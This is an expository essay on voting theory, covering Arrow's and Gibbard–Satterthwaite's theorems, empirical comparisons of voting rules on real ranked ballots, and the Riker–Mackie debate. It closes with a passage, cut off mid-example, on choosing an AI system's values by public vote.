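Each way of counting ranked ballots has its own fault. Majorities can form a cycle, clones can change a Borda result, and a candidate can lose an instant runoff by gaining support. A better rule can avoid some of these faults, but several theorems show that no rule can avoid them all.

### Arrow's five conditions

Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn a profile into a ranking of all the candidates, with ties allowed. In the table, X Pᵢ Y means voter *i* prefers X to Y, and X Rᵢ Y means she likes X at least as much as Y. Without the *i*, P and R describe the ranking that the rule produces. R* is the ranking it produces from a second profile.

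| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every possible profile. | F(R₁, …, Rₙ) exists for all rankings R₁, …, Rₙ. |
| Ordering | The result ranks every pair and contains no cycles. | X R Y or Y R X; and if X R Y and Y R Z, then X R Z. |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers X to Y, X ranks above Y. | If X Pᵢ Y for every *i*, then X P Y. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of X and Y depends only on how each voter ranks those two. | If every Rᵢ and Rᵢ* agree on X and Y, then X R Y exactly when X R* Y. |
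| Non-dictatorship | No voter always gets her way. | No *i* exists such that X Pᵢ Y implies X P Y for all X and Y and every profile. |

Arrow proved that with at least two voters and at least three candidates, no rule meets all five conditions. Head-to-head majorities fail only the ordering condition, because they can produce cycles. Plurality and the Borda count fail independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that plurality also fails weak Pareto. If nobody puts X or Y first, the two tie at zero votes even when everyone prefers X to Y.

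The encyclopedia shows how the Borda count fails independence with an example of 15 voters, given here with new letters.

| Voters | 1st (3) | 2nd (2) | 3rd (1) | 4th (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | B | D |
| 6 | A | B | D | C |
| 8 | B | A | C | D |

B wins with 37 points, followed by A with 36, C with 11 and D with 6. Suppose the single voter in the top row changes her ballot to A, C, D, B. She still ranks A above B and no other ballot changes, so seven voters still prefer A to B and eight prefer B to A. Yet A now wins by 37 points to 36. The order of A and B has changed because one voter moved C and D, neither of whom had any chance of winning.

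### How one voter becomes a dictator

In *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, Geanakoplos (2005) shows how to find the dictator under any rule that meets the other four conditions. The argument for three candidates has four steps.

1. *If every voter ranks B first or last, B must finish first or last.* Suppose instead that A finishes level with B or higher, and B finishes level with C or higher. Let every voter who ranks A above C swap the two. B stands at one end of every ballot, so nobody's order of A and B, or of B and C, has to change. By independence, A still finishes no lower than B, and B no lower than C, so A finishes no lower than C. But everyone now prefers C to A, which by weak Pareto puts C above A. This is a contradiction.
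2. *One voter moves B from last to first.* Start with B last on every ballot, so that B finishes last, and let the voters move B to first place one at a time. B finishes first once they have all done so. Since B can never finish in the middle, a single voter's move must take B off the bottom and straight to the top. She is the *pivotal voter*.
3. *The pivotal voter decides between A and C.* Let her rank A, B, C. Voters who moved before her keep B first, and those after her keep B last, but they may all rank A and C as they like. Everyone's order of A and B is now the same as just before her move, when B finished last, so A ranks above B. Everyone's order of B and C is the same as just after her move, when B finished first, so B ranks above C. A therefore ranks above C, whatever the others think. By independence, B's position on the ballots cannot affect this, so she gets her way whenever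 she prefers A to C. The same argument works if she prefers C to A.
4. *She decides the other pairs too.* Repeating the argument with C in B's place produces a voter who decides between A and B. The pivotal voter changed the order of A and B in step 2 while everyone else's ballots stayed the same, so she must be that voter. The same reasoning covers B and C.

Independence requires the rule to compare each pair of candidates separately, and the ordering condition requires the results to form a consistent ranking. Only following a single voter's ranking can guarantee this every time. That would make the voter a dictator, so voting rules used in practice violate another condition instead, usually independence.

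### A ballot where lying pays

The voter in the example had a good reason to change her ballot. If her true ranking is C, A, B, D, then B, her third choice, wins when she votes honestly, and A, her second choice, wins when she submits the false ballot. She has to move A to the top and B to the bottom, because either change alone would leave A and B tied.

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that nearly every rule has this weakness. They considered rules *f* that choose one winner from each profile. A rule is *strategy-proof* if no voter can ever get a result she prefers by submitting a false ranking. In symbols, there is no profile, voter *i* and false ranking Rᵢ′ for which

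*f*(R₁, …, Rᵢ′, …, Rₙ) Pᵢ *f*(R₁, …, Rᵢ, …, Rₙ)

A voting rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever get a better result by casting a false ballot. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that a strategy-proof rule that accepts every possible set of ballots must either let one voter always decide the winner or limit the possible winners to two at most. Majority rule between two candidates is strategy-proof, because a false ballot can only help the candidate the voter likes less.

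The theorem shows that a voter can gain by lying when the other ballots fall a certain way, not that voters will often find a lie that helps them. The voter in the example needed to know that A and B were within a point of each other. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that, for some rules other than instant runoff, finding a useful lie can also require a very hard calculation.

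Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees argued in 2008 that some tactical voting is harmless. In the American presidential election of 2000, some supporters of the minor candidate Ralph Nader voted for Al Gore to stop George W. Bush. Dowding and van Hees call this *sincere* manipulation because these voters did prefer Gore to Bush. It is the only kind that plurality allows. The voter in the Borda example misstated her preference by ranking B below D, the candidate she liked least. The distinction is reasonable, although even sincere manipulation hides support for candidates such as Nader.

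### Two districts that agree on a loser

Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem apply to a fixed group of voters. Another difficulty appears when groups combine. In this example, two districts, each with 13 voters, use instant runoff.

| Ranking | District 1 | District 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| B, A, C | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 3 | 3 |
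| C, B, A | 6 | 0 | 6 |

In district 1, B goes out first and A beats C by 7 to 6. In district 2, C goes out first and A beats B by 7 to 6. But if officials pool the 26 ballots, A has eight first choices while B and C have nine each, so A goes out first and B beats C by 17 to 9.

In district 1, B would beat A head to head by 9 to 4, and in district 2, C would beat A by the same score. Each district eliminates the rival who would beat A there, but both rivals survive the first round of the pooled count. In the inversions in earlier sections, the losing side won at least some districts. Here A wins every district and B wins none, so A would win any district count, however the districts were weighted.

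Scoring rules avoid this problem because a candidate's overall total is the sum of their district totals, so a candidate with the highest total in both districts must also have the highest total overall. In each of these districts, the Borda count gives B 16 points, C 12 and A 11, so the pooled totals are 32, 24 and 22.

John Smith in 1973 and Peyton Young in 1975 proved the converse, Smith for rules that rank all the candidates and Young for rules that choose winners. Young's consistency condition is that if two groups of voters share any winners, exactly those candidates win when the groups combine. A rule that meets this condition and treats all voters alike and all candidates alike must be a scoring rule, perhaps with further lists of points to break ties. A single list is enough if a large enough group always outweighs a small group that joins it.

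Geometry helps explain why. With three candidates, a profile lists how many voters chose each of the six possible rankings, so it is a point in six-dimensional space. Pooling two groups adds their points. If A must win the pooled count whenever A wins both separate ones, the region where A wins can have no dents, and flat boundaries separate it from the regions where others win. A flat boundary corresponds to giving each ballot a fixed score based on its ranking. Under instant runoff, the points for the two districts both lie in A's region, but their sum lies in B's.

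Smith and Young assumed that voters rank the candidates. Myerson showed in *Axiomatic derivation of scoring rules without the ordering assumption* that a similar result holds for other ballots, including those on which voters rate the candidates.

Condorcet methods also fail the pooling test. Most of these methods elect B in the previous section's cycle of 39 voters. Suppose a second group has 15 voters, of whom eight rank B, A, C and seven rank A, B, C. B beats both rivals in this group, so B wins here too. But among all 54 voters, A beats B by 32 to 22 and C by 28 to 26, so every Condorcet method elects A.

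Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that no Condorcet method can avoid such conflicts. In *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, Brandt, Dong and Peters used a computer search to find that, with three candidates, the conflicts become unavoidable once there are eight voters. With seven or fewer, some versions of minimax avoid them.

Whether this is a serious fault depends on what we can infer from a group's separate result. Of the 39 voters, 25 preferred A to B, and B won only because the cycle meant that every candidate lost to another. Adding the second group removes the cycle, and with it the reason for overriding that majority. Someone who thinks majorities should decide can therefore accept the conflict. The conflict is harder to defend in the instant-runoff example, where A's two victories depended on the order of elimination.

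### Better off at home

Scoring rules also guarantee that casting an honest ballot never gives a voter a worse result than staying home. A ballot that ranks X above Y gives X at least as many points as Y, so it cannot turn a victory for X into one for Y. Instant runoff lacks this guarantee, as the example of the 6,000 Palin voters in Alaska showed. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet method lacks it too when there are four or more candidates.

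Eleven voters illustrate this. Four rank the candidates A, B, C, D; two rank them B, C, D, A; three rank them C, D, A, B; and two rank them D, A, B, C. Two more people, who both rank them D, A, C, B, are deciding whether to vote. Minimax elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest.

| Worst defeat | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two stay at home | 3, by D | 7, by A | 5, by B | 7, by C |
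| The two vote | 5, by D | 9, by A | 3, by A and by B | 5, by C |

A wins if the two voters stay home, but C wins if they vote, even though both prefer A to C. This happens because their ballots widen A's defeat by D and shrink C's defeat by B. Ranked pairs, Schulze and Split Cycle all pick A in the first case and C in the second. Split Cycle guarantees that extra voters cannot make a winner lose if they all rank that candidate first, but these two rank D first, so the guarantee does not protect A.

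Moulin's proof used 25 voters. Later researchers reduced this to 12 and showed that the theorem fails for 11 or fewer. With three candidates, minimax with a fixed order for breaking ties never makes a voter regret turning up. Brandt and colleagues proved that versions of minimax are essentially the only Condorcet methods with this property. A group choosing among three candidates can therefore always elect the Condorcet winner without penalising anyone for voting, but a group choosing among four or more must choose between the two guarantees.

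### Preferences along one line

Arrow required the rule to work for every profile, but some profiles cannot produce a majority cycle. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that none can occur if the options lie along a line and every voter has *single-peaked* preferences. Such a voter has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. In symbols, if Y lies between X and Z, no voter has both X Rᵢ Y and Z Rᵢ Y.

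Suppose five people are choosing a tax rate, and their favourite rates are 10, 15, 25, 40 and 45 percent. The first three people prefer 25 percent to any higher rate, and the last three prefer it to any lower rate. The favourite of the *median voter*, who has as many people on one side as on the other, therefore wins a majority against every alternative. This result, *Black's median voter theorem*, holds for any odd number of voters. Head-to-head majorities then satisfy all of Arrow's other conditions.

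Lying doesn't help either. If the person who wants 10 percent asked for zero, the median would stay at 25. If she asked for more than 25 percent, she could only push the result further from what she wants. Moulin showed in 1980 that choosing the median is strategy-proof whenever preferences are single-peaked.

The guarantee against cycles depends on voters' preferences fitting a line, which no voting rule can ensure. With three candidates, preferences fit a line only if nobody ranks the middle candidate last. In a cycle, every candidate is ranked last by some voters. In the Alaskan election of August 2022, Begich was the natural middle candidate, but about 6 percent of the voters who ranked a second choice put him last. He was still the Condorcet winner, so small departures from a line need not cause a cycle. Larger ones can, particularly when voters care about two separate issues, as in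 McKelvey's work on agendas.

Discussion may bring people's preferences closer to fitting along a single line, by leading them to agree on what the choice is about even if they still disagree on the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2013 study of deliberative polls, in which people stated their preferences before and after discussing an issue. The results were consistent with this idea, but the evidence is still limited.

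Black's theorem identifies a Condorcet winner, but other voting rules may not elect her. Instant runoff, for example, can eliminate the candidate in the middle.

### Giving up part of the ranking

A group could also drop the ordering condition and accept an incomplete result. For example, it could rank X above Y only when everyone prefers X to Y, and leave all other pairs undecided. This rule never produces a cycle, but in a large electorate it would rank almost no pairs.

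Requiring "ranks above" but not "ties with" to be transitive helps little. Gibbard proved in 1969 that if such a rule still compares every pair and meets Arrow's other conditions, it must give power to an *oligarchy*, a group whose members get their way when they agree and can each stop a candidate from ranking above another. A smaller group makes the rule more like a dictatorship, and a larger one produces more deadlock.

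Weak Pareto, which requires a rule to rank A above B whenever every voter does, is harder to give up because the rules that become possible without it are no use for elections. One produces the same ranking whatever the ballots, and another produces the reverse of a single voter's ranking. Still, unanimous agreement can be a poor reason to choose something. Two men might both prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning.

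Weakening independence is more practical. The Borda count meets Maskin's weaker version, but the price is its weakness to burying and clones.

### Drawing a ballot

Officials could also avoid these limits by drawing one ballot at random and adopting its ranking, which would give every voter an equal chance of being the dictator. The probability that A ranks above B would then be the share of voters who prefer A to B, and voters' opinions of other candidates would not affect it. Nobody would gain by lying, because a ballot matters only if officials draw it, and then it decides the whole ranking.

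The method gives compromise candidates no advantage. On Alaska's ballots from August 2022, Peltola would have had a 40 percent chance of winning, Palin 31 percent and Begich 29 percent, although majorities preferred Begich to each of the others. A fringe candidate with 1 percent of first choices would have a 1 percent chance of winning.

Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with three or more candidates, drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice is the only method that never lets a voter gain by lying and never elects a candidate when every voter prefers the same rival. Some voters' ballots may have a better chance of being drawn than others. Maximal lotteries always elect a Condorcet winner if there is one, so voters can sometimes gain by lying.

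### Ratings instead of rankings

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. Under *approval voting*, each voter approves of as many candidates as she likes, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. Under *score voting*, she gives each candidate a number, say from 0 to 10, and the highest total wins. Under both rules, a candidate's total depends only on the ratings for that candidate, so changing the ratings of C cannot change the order of A and B if their own ratings stay the same.

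The price is that the ratings must mean the same thing to different voters. Suppose three people rate two candidates.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Voters 2 and 3, each | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 18 | 12 |

A wins. If voters 2 and 3 had the same opinions but tended to use the whole scale, they would give A 0 and B 10, and B would win 20 to 10. A's win is meaningful only if voter 1 really cares five times as much about the choice as each of the others.

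The new ratings of voters 2 and 3 are five times their old ratings, minus 20, which stretches and shifts the scale without changing anyone's order. In 1970, Amartya Sen proved that if such changes must never affect the outcome, even when each voter's scale changes by a different amount, Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds. So it isn't enough to know how strongly each person feels on her own scale. A group can add up the values if everyone's units are comparable. If only the line between good and bad is comparable, it can count how many people rate each option good or bad.

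Arrow thought in 1951 that comparing satisfaction between people had no meaning. People do compare it in everyday life, for instance when they give up a seat to someone who needs it more. But a ballot records only marks, and some voters grade more harshly than others, so the same mark can reflect different levels of satisfaction.

Voters may also change their ratings when new candidates enter. Suppose three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, and each rates their favorite 10 and the other candidate 0. A wins by 30 points to 20. Then C enters. The first three voters dislike C far more than B, so they now rate A 10, B 8 and C 0. The other two still rate B 10 and A 0, and they give C 5. B now wins with 44 points against 30 for A and 10 for C, so C has changed the winner despite finishing far behind. Rated ballots prevent this only if people judge candidates by a fixed standard rather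 than against one another.

Gibbard's 1973 result covers every kind of ballot, not only rankings, so score and approval voting are also open to strategy. If voters 2 and 3 in the table really mean 4 and 6, they can still elect B by exaggerating. Score voting therefore favours people who exaggerate over those who give moderate, honest ratings. Approval voting leaves less room for exaggeration, but a voter who prefers A to B and B to C still has to decide whether to approve of B as well as A. Approving of B might help B beat A, and not approving might let C beat B. Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn showed in 1978 that honest approval is always her best choice only if she divides the candidates into two groups and is indifferent within each.

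Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed using the *median* grade, the one in the middle when all the grades are in order, because exaggeration has less effect on it.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 7 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Y | 8 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

If voter 1 raises X's grade from 7 to 10, the median stays at 6. Balinski and Laraki proved that the median and similar methods are the only reasonable ones under which no voter can bring a candidate's final grade closer to her honest grade by reporting a different one. But voter 1 may care more about who wins than about the exact grades. She prefers Y, and if she gives X a 0, X's median falls to 3 and Y wins. A simple majority would also have chosen Y, because voters 1 and 3 both prefer Y to X.

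## How often the rules disagree on real ballots

The theorems show that every voting rule fails on some profile, but not how often such profiles occur. When election officials publish ranked ballots, researchers can help answer that question by applying several rules to the same ballots and checking whether the winner changes.

### Elections without a Condorcet winner

Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, looked for Condorcet winners in nearly 2,000 elections and more than 22,000 online polls.

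| Ballots | Number | Average candidates | Average voters | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American elections, 1998–2024 | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 99.6% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 98.7% |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 100% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 9* | 33* | 73.6% |

(*Averages for the polls that had a Condorcet winner. The American figures include 28 elections within the American Psychological Association.)

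Only 16 of the 1,936 elections (0.8 percent) had no Condorcet winner, compared with at least 8.8 percent if the ballots were random.

The online polls had a Condorcet winner much less often, but cycles don't explain every case without one. In a group of about 30 people, a head-to-head contest can easily end in an exact tie, which can also prevent any option from beating every rival. Either way, a small group choosing among many options cannot count on having a Condorcet winner.

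Minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze, the main Condorcet methods, elected the same candidate in 14 of the 16 elections without a Condorcet winner. The other two elections involved ties.

### How often the winner changes

Plurality and the Borda count disagree most often. Fox and Bruyns report that McCune and McCune compared several rules on American ranked-choice ballots and found that every pair of rules agreed in most elections. Plurality and a version of the Borda count agreed least often, about 76 percent of the time. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) gives a similar figure for those two rules, 74 percent, on a different collection of ballots. In that collection, instant runoff and a runoff of the top two agreed most often, 96 percent of the time.

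The rules agreed less often in elections without a Condorcet winner. In those elections, the Borda count often agreed with Copeland's method, while plurality, the top-two runoff and instant runoff, which all depend heavily on first choices, often agreed with one another.

Instant runoff rarely fails to elect a Condorcet winner. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, collected 182 elections in which no candidate had a majority of first choices. They left out elections with a first-choice majority because most of instant runoff's faults cannot occur in them.

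| What the ballots show | Elections out of 182 |
|---|---|
| The Condorcet winner lost | 2 |
| Removing one or more losers would have changed the winner | 3 |
| The winner could have lost by gaining support | 3 |
| A loser could have won by losing support | 2 |
| Some voters would have done better by staying at home | 1 |
| Some voters would have done better by ranking a compromise candidate first | 7 |
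| The winner finished with less than half of all the votes cast | 95 |

Of the 182 elections, 181 had a Condorcet winner, and instant runoff elected that candidate in 179 of them. The two Condorcet winners who lost were Begich in Alaska and Montroll in Burlington. The 182 elections exclude at least 100 that someone won outright, and including those would make the failures even rarer.

The figure in the last row is far larger because of exhausted ballots. In 72 of the elections, voters could not rank every candidate because the ballot had too few places, and in 57 of those the winner ended with less than half of the votes cast. Winners also fell short of half in 38 of the other 110 elections. In a 2010 race for San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the winner ended with 24.3 percent of the votes cast.

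Scottish ballots give similar results for monotonicity. *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (2023) examines 1,079 elections and finds each type of failure in roughly 1 to 4 percent of them. All but 30 filled several seats, so the figures are not directly comparable with the American ones.

### Close three-way races

Alaska, Burlington and a 2021 city council race in Minneapolis account for 13 of the 18 failures in the first six rows of the table. In each of these races, the third-placed candidate was close behind the second. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) points out that with three candidates, instant runoff fails to elect a Condorcet winner only if that candidate has the fewest first choices.

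In Minneapolis, when three candidates remained, Yusra Arab had 3,236 votes, Robin Wonsley Worlobah had 2,879 and Cam Gordon had 2,800. Gordon was eliminated, and Worlobah beat Arab by fewer than 20 votes. But more voters preferred Gordon to Worlobah than the reverse, and more preferred Arab to Gordon, so the three formed a cycle in which each lost to one of the others.

Different rules give different winners for a 2022 school board race in Oakland, California. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) gives the first choices as 9,977 for Nick Resnick, 8,176 for Pecolia Manigo, 8,147 for Mike Hutchinson and 269 for write-in candidates. Resnick would have won under plurality. He would also have beaten Manigo in a top-two runoff, which Hutchinson missed by 29 votes. Under instant runoff, the write-in candidates were eliminated first, and their transferred votes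 put Hutchinson ahead of Manigo. Hutchinson then beat Resnick. The winner under the Borda count depends on which version of it is used.

Head-to-head contests don't produce a clear winner either, because each of the three candidates lost to one of the others. According to Todd and Volić, Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. A high rate of agreement across all elections doesn't mean the rules will agree in a race like this one.

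### Ballots that leave candidates out

Many voters rank only one or two candidates, so researchers have to decide how to treat the candidates left off a ballot. Fox and Bruyns tested several methods on 421 American elections. With three candidates, their Borda count gives three points for first place, two for second and one for third. A ballot that names only one candidate can be scored in at least three ways, and in a 2022 election for the Alaska House, the winner depended on which way was used.

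| Points from a ballot that ranks only one candidate | That candidate | Each of the others | Winner in House District 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full points for the name listed, none for the rest | 3 | 0 | Sarah Vance |
| Fewer points for a shorter ballot | 1 | 0 | Louis Flora |
| Full points, with the remainder shared equally | 3 | 1.5 | Louis Flora |

Vance, a Republican, was the first choice of 52 percent of the voters, so she would have won under plurality, instant runoff or any Condorcet method. But 3,907 of her 4,960 supporters ranked nobody else. The second method reduces the value of their ballots, and the third gives half of their unused points to Flora, an independent. Fox and Bruyns tested five versions of the Borda count, and this was the only one of the 421 elections in which a majority's first choice lost under more than one version.

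Short ballots complicate Condorcet methods too. In the Minneapolis cycle, Arab's defeat had the smallest margin, so minimax as described earlier would elect her. Todd and Volić list Worlobah as the minimax winner, which is the result if defeats are measured by the winning side's votes instead of the margin. Gordon beat Worlobah with only 3,708 votes, fewer than the winning side had in either of the other contests, because many of Arab's supporters ranked neither Gordon nor Worlobah. If every voter ranked every candidate, the two measures would always agree.

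*Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026), which models voters using survey data, finds that the differences between instant runoff and Condorcet methods largely disappear once the model includes partial ballots. Theoretical comparisons that assume complete rankings may therefore exaggerate how much switching between these methods would change in practice.

### Ballots cast under another rule

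Nearly all the American ballots come from elections that used instant runoff. Under the Borda count, some of the same voters might rank rivals lower than they truly prefer them, and parties might nominate several similar candidates. The rates above therefore measure how often the rules give different winners from the same ballots, not how often changing the rule would change who holds office.

Voters may adapt more slowly than parties. Alaska held a regular House election in November 2022, three months after Begich lost the special election. The August results had shown Palin's supporters that Begich was the stronger Republican against Peltola, but according to Graham-Squire and McCune, Palin finished ahead of him again, by about 5,000 first choices. One election is weak evidence, especially as neither the rule nor the three main candidates had changed.

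### French voters try other ballots

Field experiments partly solve this problem by giving voters the other rule's ballot to fill in. For *Approval Voting*, Laslier and Vander Straeten (2003) set up extra voting booths in the town of Gy-les-Nonains and in parts of Orsay during the French presidential election of 2002. They had written to every registered voter there a week earlier to explain approval voting. Of the 3,246 people who voted officially, 2,597 (80 percent) also took part in the experiment. On average they approved of about three of the 16 candidates.

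The two places were not typical of France, and they differed from each other. Jean-Marie Le Pen had 20 percent of the official vote in Gy and 9 percent in Orsay. To estimate a national result, the researchers gave each candidate a weight for how well the candidate turned approval into official votes. Le Pen's weight was 1.16 and the centrist François Bayrou's was 0.49. Under this model, someone who approved of only those two would vote for Le Pen with probability 1.16/(1.16 + 0.49), or about 70 percent.

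| Candidate | Official first round | Estimated approval |
|---|---|---|
| Jacques Chirac | 19.9% | 36.7% |
| Jean-Marie Le Pen | 16.9% | 25.1% |
| Lionel Jospin | 16.2% | 32.9% |
| François Bayrou | 6.8% | 27.1% |

Le Pen falls from second place to fourth. He trails Bayrou by so little that Laslier and Vander Straeten say only that he would have come third or fourth. He trails Jospin by more, which makes that result more convincing. Chirac would still have been president.

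In a later experiment, in 2012, score voting also favoured candidates with broad support, while the official system favoured those who aroused strong feelings. In 2017, Kamwa, Joseph and Roger asked voters at three polling stations to test instant runoff and a Borda count, and the results differed from the official ones (*An Experiment of two Voting Methods in Martinique during the first round*).

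The 2022 French presidential election was an exception to the usual pattern. *Voter Autrement 2022* (2026) reports that a representative sample of 1,972 participants tried approval voting, score voting and a method based on median grades. Emmanuel Macron, the official winner, also won under all three methods, and the order of the other candidates stayed fairly stable under two of them.

In these experiments, voters filled in ballots for the rule being tested, which is not possible when researchers recount old ballots. But the candidates had campaigned under the official rule, and because the experimental vote did not decide who took office, participants had less reason to vote tactically than in a real election.

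### Guessing the rankings of 1860

For older elections, researchers have to guess the rankings. In 1860 Abraham Lincoln won 39.8 percent of the popular vote, Stephen Douglas 29.4, John Breckinridge 18.2 and John Bell 12.6, but nobody recorded voters' second choices. For *Would the Borda Count Have Avoided the Civil War?*, Tabarrok and Spector (1999) asked 100 historians to estimate how each candidate's supporters ranked the others. They averaged the 13 usable answers and compared the result with an estimate that the political scientist William Riker had published in 1982.

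The estimates differ most over Lincoln's supporters. Riker thought that about three quarters of them ranked Bell second, while in the historians' average, a small majority ranked Douglas second. The next table gives the results, along with those for instant runoff, which follow from the same rankings.

| Rule | Riker's estimate | Historians' average |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Lincoln | Lincoln |
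| Instant runoff | Douglas | Douglas |
| Borda count | Douglas | Douglas |
| One point for each of a voter's top two | Bell | Douglas |
| Head-to-head contests | A cycle: Douglas beats Lincoln, Lincoln beats Bell, Bell beats Douglas | Douglas beats everyone |

(The article prints one ranking twice for Breckinridge's supporters. The second must be Breckinridge, Bell, Douglas, Lincoln, which gives the published margin between Douglas and Lincoln. The article also puts every margin in the cycle below one percentage point, but the rankings give margins of about three to nine points.)

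The case for Douglas depends heavily on a guess about how that group ranked him against Lincoln. In the historians' average, 11 percent of all voters held this ranking, and Douglas beats Lincoln by 58 percent to 42. If those voters had preferred Lincoln to Douglas, Lincoln would have won by 53 to 47. Some of them may have preferred Lincoln, because Southern radicals hoped that his victory would lead to secession. The Borda result depends less on this guess, since on the historians' average Douglas would still win the Borda count if the whole group had preferred Lincoln to him.

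Tabarrok and Spector also assume that every voter could choose among all four candidates, although none of them ran electors in every state. They count votes nationally, although the Electoral College gave Lincoln a large advantage. Tabarrok later called the example "somewhat tongue in cheek" in Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025). The reconstruction is good evidence that Lincoln's plurality did not prove he was the voters' preferred candidate, but weak evidence about whom they did prefer.

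### Riker and Mackie on the popular will

In *Liberalism against Populism*, Riker concluded from such cases that elections cannot reveal a popular will. He argued that if several fair rules elect different candidates from the same preferences, the result depends partly on the rule. Cycles also let whoever controls the agenda influence the result, and tactical voting hides people's real preferences, so an observer cannot tell which results are arbitrary. He thought the value of elections lay in letting voters remove bad rulers.

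The political theorist Gerry Mackie replied in 2003 that cycles are rare, that reasonable rules usually give the same result when preferences are realistic, and that Riker's historical examples rest on poor evidence. He thought Douglas was the median voter's choice in 1860, and that Lincoln won because the electoral system ignored many voters' preference for Douglas over Lincoln. In his view, a defender of democracy need not defend that system.

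The evidence on cycles in public elections favours Mackie, since more than 99 percent of the elections that Todd and Volić examined had a Condorcet winner. Insincere rankings may conceal some cycles, as Riker could object, but most of these ballots came from transferable-vote systems, where it is hard for voters to work out which false ranking would help them. There is also no obvious reason why insincere rankings would nearly always remove cycles rather than create them. Riker's argument is stronger for legislatures, where leaders can design the options and choose the order of votes, but ballots from public elections do not test it there.

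The evidence supports Riker more on disagreement between rules. Plurality and the Borda count elect different candidates in about a quarter of the elections studied, too often to dismiss. But his conclusion depends on the competing rules being equally good, and plurality ignores everything below a voter's first choice. Instant runoff and Condorcet methods, which use more of the ballot, elected different candidates in only about 1 percent of the American elections where no one won a first-round majority.

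Riker's description fits Oakland, where for each candidate a majority preferred some other candidate, and the rules split between Hutchinson and Resnick. It fits Alaska less well, since Begich was the Condorcet winner and should have won by that standard. Begich also won under all five versions of the Borda count that Fox and Bruyns tried, so someone who prefers that rule to head-to-head majorities would choose him too.

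## Choosing an AI system's values by vote

In Oakland and Alaska, the law had already settled who could vote, what question would be on the ballot and how officials would count the votes. A company that wants its AI system to follow the public's values has to make these decisions itself. They are ethical decisions, so designers would still impose some of their own ethics on everyone else, which some of them hope to avoid by holding a vote.

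### Three decisions before any vote

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that society has no single aggregate view for an AI system to discover. It has many, and three decisions determine which one the system will follow:

- *Standing*: whose views count?
- *Measurement*: how do the designers find out what those people value?
- *Aggregation*: how do they combine the answers?

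Elections normally exclude children, and about a quarter of the world's people are under 15. Future generations can't vote either, though they may vastly outnumber the living. If AI systems ever deserved a say, someone could copy one until the copies outvoted everyone else. Whose preferences count also matters in more ordinary cases. A self-driving car that learns only from its passengers may drive faster than the people who breathe its exhaust would like.

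People's values are hard to measure because the results depend on the method. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The rates ranged from −6 percent, which makes the future more valuable than the present, to infinity, which makes it worthless. Some of the spread reflected what was at stake, such as money or health, but much of it seems to have come from how the researchers measured the rates. The method can matter even for one person. If an environmentalist likes to drive fast, a car that learns her values by watching her will go faster than one that asks her about them.

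Designers who never choose a rule for combining people's views still apply one. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it, so a vocal minority taught it to be obscene. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that training on people's comparisons of responses can amount to a Borda count. The next section examines how.

Designers cannot leave these decisions to the AI system. It could hold a vote on who should vote, but someone must first decide who takes part in that vote. American women, for example, first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.

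Baum concludes that designers can't avoid thinking about ethics by using a vote. He is less critical of designers who use a vote to be fair, since it still reduces how much of their own ethics they impose. Giving every adult one vote is a moral choice, but it is easier to justify to the people affected than a moral theory the designers happen to hold.

### Extrapolating what people would want

Baum's argument applies to *coherent extrapolated volition*, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 for a future AI system powerful enough to take over the world. The system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had "grown up farther together", and it would act on those wishes where they agreed.

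Yudkowsky didn't want the programmers to have a larger vote than anyone else, but his proposal already answers all three of Baum's questions. It gives standing to humans, so animals count only as far as people would care about them. It measures people's wishes after reflection, although people may reach different conclusions if they reflect together rather than alone. Reflection also doesn't always improve a view. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, concluded by reasoning that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. On aggregation, Yudkowsky suggested that a strong preference held by 10 percent of humanity might counter a muddled one held by 60 percent. The system would then need a common scale for the strength of different people's wishes, a difficulty that score voting also faces.

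A defender could reply that the proposal requires people's wishes to be *coherent*. Most reasonable voting rules pick the option that nearly everyone prefers, so the choice of rule matters less if the system acts only where nearly everyone would agree. But this makes the proposal a kind of supermajority rule. Someone still has to set the threshold and decide what happens when people's wishes conflict, and nobody knows how often they would still conflict after reflection.

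### A hundred people and a risky request

Suppose a company has decided whose views count and how to measure them. It asks 100 people to rank three policies for requests that are useful but open to misuse: refuse (X), help with limits (Y) and help fully (Z). The people belong to three groups, which could be countries or professions.

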